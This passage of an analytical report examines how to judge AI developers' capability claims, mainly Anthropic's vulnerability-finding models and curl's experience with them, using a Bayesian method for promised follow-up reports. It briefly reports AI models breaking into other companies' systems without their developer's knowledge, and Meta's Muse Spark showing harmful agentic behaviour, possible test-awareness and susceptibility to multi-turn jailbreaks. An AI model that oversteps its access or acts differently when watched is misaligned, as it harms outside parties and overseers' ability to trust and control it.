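Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the 1,868 ledger findings that both had rated. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the most serious rating. The firms agreed on 170 of them (56%) and lowered most of the rest to high.

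Findings that the firms rejected or downgraded in review were less likely to reach the ledger, so the same data could misleadingly suggest that Claude's judgement improved greatly after May. Of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms put 96% in one of those two categories, compared with 62.4% in May.

Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found in September that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Garrity suspected that Claude was using a generic prompt, and complained that the ledger omits the CVSS metrics, the standard inputs for scoring severity, so nobody can see where the ratings diverge. Anthropic points out that maintainers apply rules specific to their projects, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

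Maintainers also have a reason to rate flaws low, because a lower rating means less urgent work. Overloaded projects have begun to use stricter criteria for what counts as a vulnerability.

### curl's three encounters with Anthropic's models

The best-documented maintainer experience comes from curl, a file-transfer tool with about 176,000 lines of code that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes how his team judges each report.

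The first scan was in May. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent several hours on them and found one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The model's report also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

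Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. He also warned that curl is only one project, and an unusual one. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. A scan that finds little in such code can't show how the model would do on less carefully checked code.

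In September a researcher at Anthropic, Luna Tong, used OSS Scanner, not yet open to the public, to find a much more serious flaw in curl. A malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time and rated its severity high, which his project had done only twice since 2021. He moved the next release up by two weeks to fix it. The May report had covered curl's HTTP/2 code, where this flaw was, and found no memory errors. If the flaw was already there, Mythos Preview missed it.

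The third encounter began on 5 November, when an automated email from OSS Scanner announced 45 vulnerabilities. The model had rated one of them medium and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives his team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

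The completely wrong report had the facts backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's true positive rate using an interim count, in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports as vulnerabilities. That count is not a fair test of the rate, because the outside firms had not reviewed these reports and a rejected report could still describe a real bug. By curl's final count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) did, which is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The model was worse at judging which bugs were vulnerabilities. It called all 45 problems vulnerabilities, but only five were. Stenberg found the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to use that word. curl had also just tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 real bugs that didn't qualify might have done so a few months earlier.

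Anthropic's own trial of OSS Scanner had a more favorable result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reported that penetration testers examined 97 findings that the model had rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. This trial and curl's 45 reports measure different things, because the testers were not the maintainers and examined only findings with those ratings. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit.

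Even good reports take time to handle. Stenberg wrote that curl's main maintainers were overloaded, and the project had refused vulnerability reports throughout July to let them recover. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that others can help. When Stenberg described the 45 reports, eleven of the bugs still needed attention.

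### CVE records and attacks

Counts of published vulnerabilities depend less on Anthropic's own records, but it is hard to tell what makes them rise. Epoch AI's analysis of CVE records found that 21 large organisations published serious flaws at far above their usual rate in April and May. It could not determine whether this came from a better model or from more intensive searching. The rise also extended well beyond Project Glasswing. The number of CVEs was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to Garrity's July report. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had launched their own flaw-finding systems in May, and that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June and a record 622 in July.

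The 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are 0.5% of those published this year. That share understates the programme's reach, because a partner that fixes a flaw in its own product may not mention Anthropic, and maintainers often fix a bug without requesting a CVE. Anthropic's dashboard lists more than twice as many GitHub advisories (another kind of public notice) as CVEs.

Garrity also checked how many AI-found flaws attackers had used. He could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, and 14 of them (1.3%) had known attacks, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic by November, attackers had used two (0.5%), one in the publishing software Ghost and the other in a file-sharing server. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 1.6%, so this rate may not differ from the usual one.

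Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be attacked, and that the hype has run ahead of the evidence. The first conclusion is reasonable for now, though the main tools ran for only part of the half-year and attacks often come months after a CVE appears. Whether the second holds depends on which claim he means. Anthropic warned in April about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos Preview. Flaws that defenders found first, and often fixed before publishing, are a poor sample for testing that warning. A low rate of attacks would also be expected if the defenders' head start had worked.

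### What each number measures

| Number | What it mainly measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 6,009 valid of 6,376 reviewed | Finding ability: how often a reviewed finding is a real bug | Reviewers did not choose findings at random |
| 96 genuine of 97 in the scanner trial | Finding ability | Covers only findings the model rated high or critical |
| 41 real bugs, five of them vulnerabilities, in curl's 45 reports | Finding ability and judgement of severity | One project, which other tools had already searched |
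| 6,376 reviewed of 37,966 candidates | Human capacity to check | Also depends on how many reviewers Anthropic pays |
| 629 patched of 5,087 reported | Human capacity to fix | Maintainers may decide that a bug isn't worth fixing |
| 37,966 candidates | Neither | Rises with the amount of code scanned, and includes errors and repeats |
| 217 ledger entries marked fixed | Neither | Probably depends on when Anthropic reveals a finding |
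| 129,000 verified by partners | Neither | Depends on who took part and what they called verified |
| 442 CVEs | Neither | Depends on who requests a CVE and whom the record credits |
| 1.3% exploited | Neither | Reflects attackers' choices and how quickly users patch |

The best evidence of the models' ability to find flaws concerns false alarms. These counts don't show how many flaws the models miss, which could only be measured on code whose flaws the testers already know. They also don't show how much computing each finding took, because Anthropic hasn't published the total for the scans.

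The counts also don't show how good Mythos Preview is compared with other models. The November totals combine its findings with those of newer Mythos models and other Claude models. Many finding cards name the model responsible, so Anthropic could publish separate totals for each model. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how many of the 6,009 valid findings came from the model it announced in April.

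## How to judge a claim by its promised follow-up report

A reader could have worked out on 7 April how much Anthropic's 90-day report would be able to show, because the launch page gave both the claims and the report's promised contents. It is best to do this before the report comes out, because a reader who decides afterwards what it should have contained can easily ask for whatever suits the opinion they already hold.

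### A list to make on launch day

The list needs four entries for each claim:

1. The exact claim, copied from the developer's own document, with the date and the model's version.
2. The promised contents and the date they are due.
3. The evidence that would confirm the claim, and the evidence that would weaken it.
4. The people who will check the evidence, and what they are free to publish.

News reports are a poor source for the first entry. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said Mythos Preview worked "at a level surpassing all but the most skilled human security researchers". Anthropic's launch page made that comparison about AI models in general, so a reader who copied the Quartz version would have waited for evidence about a slightly different claim.

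For Mythos Preview, part of the list might have looked like this:

| Claim | Would confirm it | Would weaken it | Who could check | Promised for July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of serious flaws | Outside reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of the candidates | Reviewers reject most of the sample | Security firms, then maintainers | Partly, since the report was to cover fixed flaws |
| Flaws in every major operating system and browser | A fixed, serious flaw in each one | A system with none after the disclosure windows close | The maintainers of each system | Partly, for the same reason |
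| Better than all but the most skilled humans | A timed trial of people and the model on the same tasks | Ordinary professionals match the model | A tester with access to the model | No |
| No human help with the FreeBSD exploit | The full record of the run | Prompts that steered the model | An auditor with access to the record | No |

The last column shows that even an excellent July report would probably have left two of the four claims where they were. (Anthropic went on to publish totals and a ledger, but nothing that it called the 90-day report.)

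Ottenheimer's June summary on flyingpenguin comes closest to a published list of this kind. But the verified CVEs he asked for would have helped with only the first two rows of the table, and he didn't discuss what to conclude if no report came.

When the report arrives, the reader can mark the claim in each row as confirmed, weakened or unchanged. With a single grade for the whole report, good evidence about the number of flaws could make the reader more confident in the comparison with humans, which needs different evidence.

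### What each outcome is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. By the deadline, the developer will publish a report that outsiders can check, restate its totals, or publish nothing. A developer whose claim is true usually has evidence to show, while one whose claim is false can seldom write a report that survives checking, though it may do so by picking its best cases. The probabilities in the table are invented to fit this reasoning.

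| Outcome | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Chance that the claim is true, given the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable report | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Restated totals | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Silence | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The first result comes from dividing the chance of a true claim with a checkable report by the chance of a checkable report of any kind:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.3 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 0.92

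A follow-up report that only restates totals lowers the probability that the claim is true, even though it doesn't contradict the claim, because in this example false claims lead to such reports twice as often as true ones. If no report appears, the probability falls further but stays above one in five.

The result also depends on the starting probability and on the 0.05. A reader who begins at 20% would end at 75%, 11% or 7%. If false claims led to a checkable report 15% of the time, perhaps because outsiders could check only examples the developer had chosen, the 0.92 would fall to 0.80. The final probability can serve as p in the expected-loss rule.

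If the report comes out late, the reader should replace "silence" with the actual outcome. Applying the rule to both the silence and the report would count one event as two independent pieces of evidence.

### When confidentiality limits the report

If confidentiality rules prevent the developer from publishing most of its evidence even when the claim is true, only the probabilities for a true claim change.

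| Outcome | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Chance that the claim is true, given the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable report | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Restated totals | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Silence | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Every result is closer to the reader's starting 50%, because developers with true claims and developers with false ones now mostly publish the same thing. A reader who accepts a claim whenever its probability ends above 50% would be right 77.5% of the time with the first set of numbers and 57.5% with the second, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

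A checkable report is less convincing under strict confidentiality, because the developer can release only a small selection of its evidence, and even a developer with a weak claim can often find a few good examples.

A developer with a weak claim therefore gains from secrecy, whether or not secrecy is needed. Readers should use the second table only for evidence that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish, such as steps for attacking unpatched software, and not for a false-alarm rate.

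For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

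Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

Terms like these belong in the fourth entry on the list. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported better terms in October. Under a separate arrangement, METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only limited information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

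In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, McCandlish also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of its progress, its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy and new safety measures. This promise is fairly specific about the contents but not about the date. A reader could have set a deadline, such as 31 December, and written it down.

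### AlphaFold 3: a promise with a deadline

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. The companies did not release its code, but they gave outsiders a web server and pseudocode, which outlines a program but can't be run.

Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested in the letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that the AlphaFold3 server allowed only ten predictions a day. It also couldn't handle new drug-like molecules, so outsiders couldn't test one of the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims. One of the letter's ten authors had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

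After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the companies announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They had thus specified the contents, the users and a deadline. A writer in Undark still objected that the post was not binding, its details were vague and the deadline was far away.

The companies kept the promise with little time to spare. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told a mailing list on 11 November that the code was available for non-commercial use. Anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval.

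The first table suits this case better than the second, because safety concerns gave the companies little reason to withhold a release. GEN, a biotechnology news site, reported that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added biosecurity risk. According to Human Progress, DeepMind had defended the web server partly as a way to protect its commercial interests. A reader in May 2024 could therefore have expected a true claim to lead to a release that others could check, and would have been right to treat the lack of one by November as a bad sign.

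### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a promise without one

Google gave no dates for the documents it promised about Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April 2025, it told Fortune that the missing model card for the preview version was "forthcoming", and it published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In the card, Google promised a technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available and a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

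Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, wrote that a longer report seemed to have appeared in late June. By then, the public had been using the preview for about three months. Google had tied the release of the technical report to a step it controlled, so the report could hardly be late by Google's own terms.

The 60 British lawmakers who wrote to Google DeepMind that August asked for details the promise lacked. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a timetable for publishing future safety reports, name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

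The delay was poor evidence about the model's general ability, since anyone could try the preview. It mattered more for claims about safety, which depended on Google's own tests.

### Muse Spark: a report that fell due in 2026

When Meta launched its model Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as "within safe margins" on every severe risk the company had measured, and referred readers to a Safety & Preparedness Report for the full results. Meta promised in a second post that day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), that these reports would contain its risk assessments, test results, reasons for release and remaining limitations.

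Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had released its 158-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* the week before. The copy on Meta's website is dated 28 April, so Meta may have revised it. Readers can compare that copy with the launch post claim by claim.

| Launch post | Report | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Within safe margins on all the severe risks measured | Probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards | True only if the safeguards work |
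| Too little autonomous ability for serious cyberattacks | 65.4% on Cybench, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6; 0% on a harder test | Supported |
| No hazardous tendencies that would make loss of control likely | 47.7 on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, where GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored 0 | Weakened, though Meta considered the result acceptable |
| Noticing that it was under test may have changed its behaviour on a few tests | Signs of this in 3 of 20 tests | More precise |

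The report also disclosed weaknesses missing from the launch post. When another AI model kept adjusting its attack over several messages, it got past Muse Spark's defences 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6. One appendix gives some of the prompts and another gives confidence intervals, which help anyone trying to repeat the tests. Meta ran most of the tests itself, so outsiders can check only part of the report, but readers learned much more from it than they would have from restated totals.

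Meta published its report on the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, on launch day, 9 July (Meta, 2026), so readers did not have to rely on a promise of a later report.

### How often companies keep public commitments

These three cases are too few to give a base rate, the usual frequency of an outcome. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough one. It covers 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each indicator that its public documents show it met.

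The average score was 54% in the paper's summary and 53.3% in its results section. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7% and Apple came last with 13.3%.

Several features of the study make 54% a loose guide to whether a promised report will appear:

- The researchers counted only public evidence up to the end of 2024, so a company that kept a commitment privately got no credit.
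- They gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it.
- Some companies met the commitment on watermarking only because they made no audio or video models.
- Most of the commitments were not promises to publish a particular document by a particular date.

The scores also varied by subject. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Companies averaged only 34.4% on encouraging outsiders to report problems. A developer's announcement of what its model can do is therefore not evidence that the developer will help others test it.

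The base rate can still be used to check the invented numbers. In the first table, 77.5% of promises lead to a public document of some kind, which is close to the leading developers' scores but too optimistic for an average company. If 46% of promises ended in silence, and the probability of silence were 0.35 for true claims and 0.57 for false ones, silence would lower the claim's probability only to 0.38. Silence is weaker evidence when the company often fails to publish.

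### A demand that names its contents

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show it had succeeded. A letter from a member of Congress to Anthropic is a good example, although it concerns security incidents rather than what Mythos Preview can do.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other companies' systems in three incidents without its knowledge. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) announced a letter in August from Casar, a Texas Democrat, and a group of colleagues. They asked numbered questions, such as when Anthropic began each test and when it learned of each incident. Because the questions were specific, Casar could tell which ones Anthropic's reply had left unanswered.

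On 2 September Casar (2026) sent a second letter, which listed the gaps and asked for a public report. One gap was that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered. Casar wanted a report as detailed as the one OpenAI had published on its own incident, with a complete timeline, the results of follow-up experiments that Anthropic had mentioned, and METR's full findings. Casar ended the request by asking, "By what date?"

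A letter from a single member of Congress can't compel an answer, and Casar left it to Anthropic to propose the report's date. But anyone could later check a report against his request for missing items. METR's November report would not count as the requested report, since it was about the speed of research and METR was investigating the incidents separately.

Anthropic's April promise could have been just as specific:

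> By 6 July 2026 Anthropic will publish the CVE number of every flaw maintainers have fixed, outside reviewers' verdicts on 200 randomly drawn candidates, and the prompts, number of runs and total cost behind the FreeBSD exploit. A named outside tester will read the full record of that run and may publish an opinion without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic will list each item it withholds, with the reason and an expected release date.

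This would not have required Anthropic to describe any unpatched flaw. If the reviewers had judged 180 of the 200 candidates to be real, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate would have been about 85% to 93%, and readers would not have had to assume that the reviewed findings were typical.

### Vague promises, newer models and earlier evidence

A reader can use this method even when a promise is vague, because they check whether the evidence on their own list has arrived, not whether the developer kept its word. A developer can always declare a vague promise kept, since almost any document could count as a report on "what we've learned". Vagueness does affect the probabilities at the start. If any document will satisfy a promise, a developer with a false claim can satisfy it almost as easily as one with a true claim, so a reader should expect to learn little from the report.

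Newer models can also make a report outdated. By 9 July, three days after Anthropic's deadline, Fortune (2026) described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the company's flagship models. A buyer choosing a model that week had little use for the details of Mythos Preview. Also on 9 July, Meta replaced Muse Spark, ten weeks after the date on that model's report.

A late report on an old model still helps people who run the software in which the model found flaws, and readers can use it to judge the developer's next promise. If a developer has published a checkable report before, its silence about a later model is stronger evidence against the later claim. If such a developer would stay silent about a true claim 5% of the time rather than 10%, silence would reduce the claim's probability to about 0.13 instead of 0.22. If the developer repeats an old claim about a new model, the reader can copy any unanswered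 rows to the new list.

Other evidence may also settle a claim before the report is due. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch. The reader can then start from the updated probability. If outside tests had raised it from 50% to 80%, a checkable report would raise it to 98%, a report that only restated totals would lower it to 67%, and the absence of a report would lower it to 53%. The 53% figure is probably too low, because a developer has less reason to publish once others have confirmed its claim. A report that only quotes the outside tests adds nothing, since the reader has already counted them.

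Evidence that arrives before the report may also answer a different question. Callaway (2024), in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, described researchers' efforts in June 2024 to build fully open versions of AlphaFold 3. Nature's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024) reported that several companies had built such tools by the time DeepMind released its code. A rebuilt model that worked well was good evidence that the published method was sound, but scientists still needed DeepMind's own code and weights to check the accuracy it had reported for AlphaFold 3.
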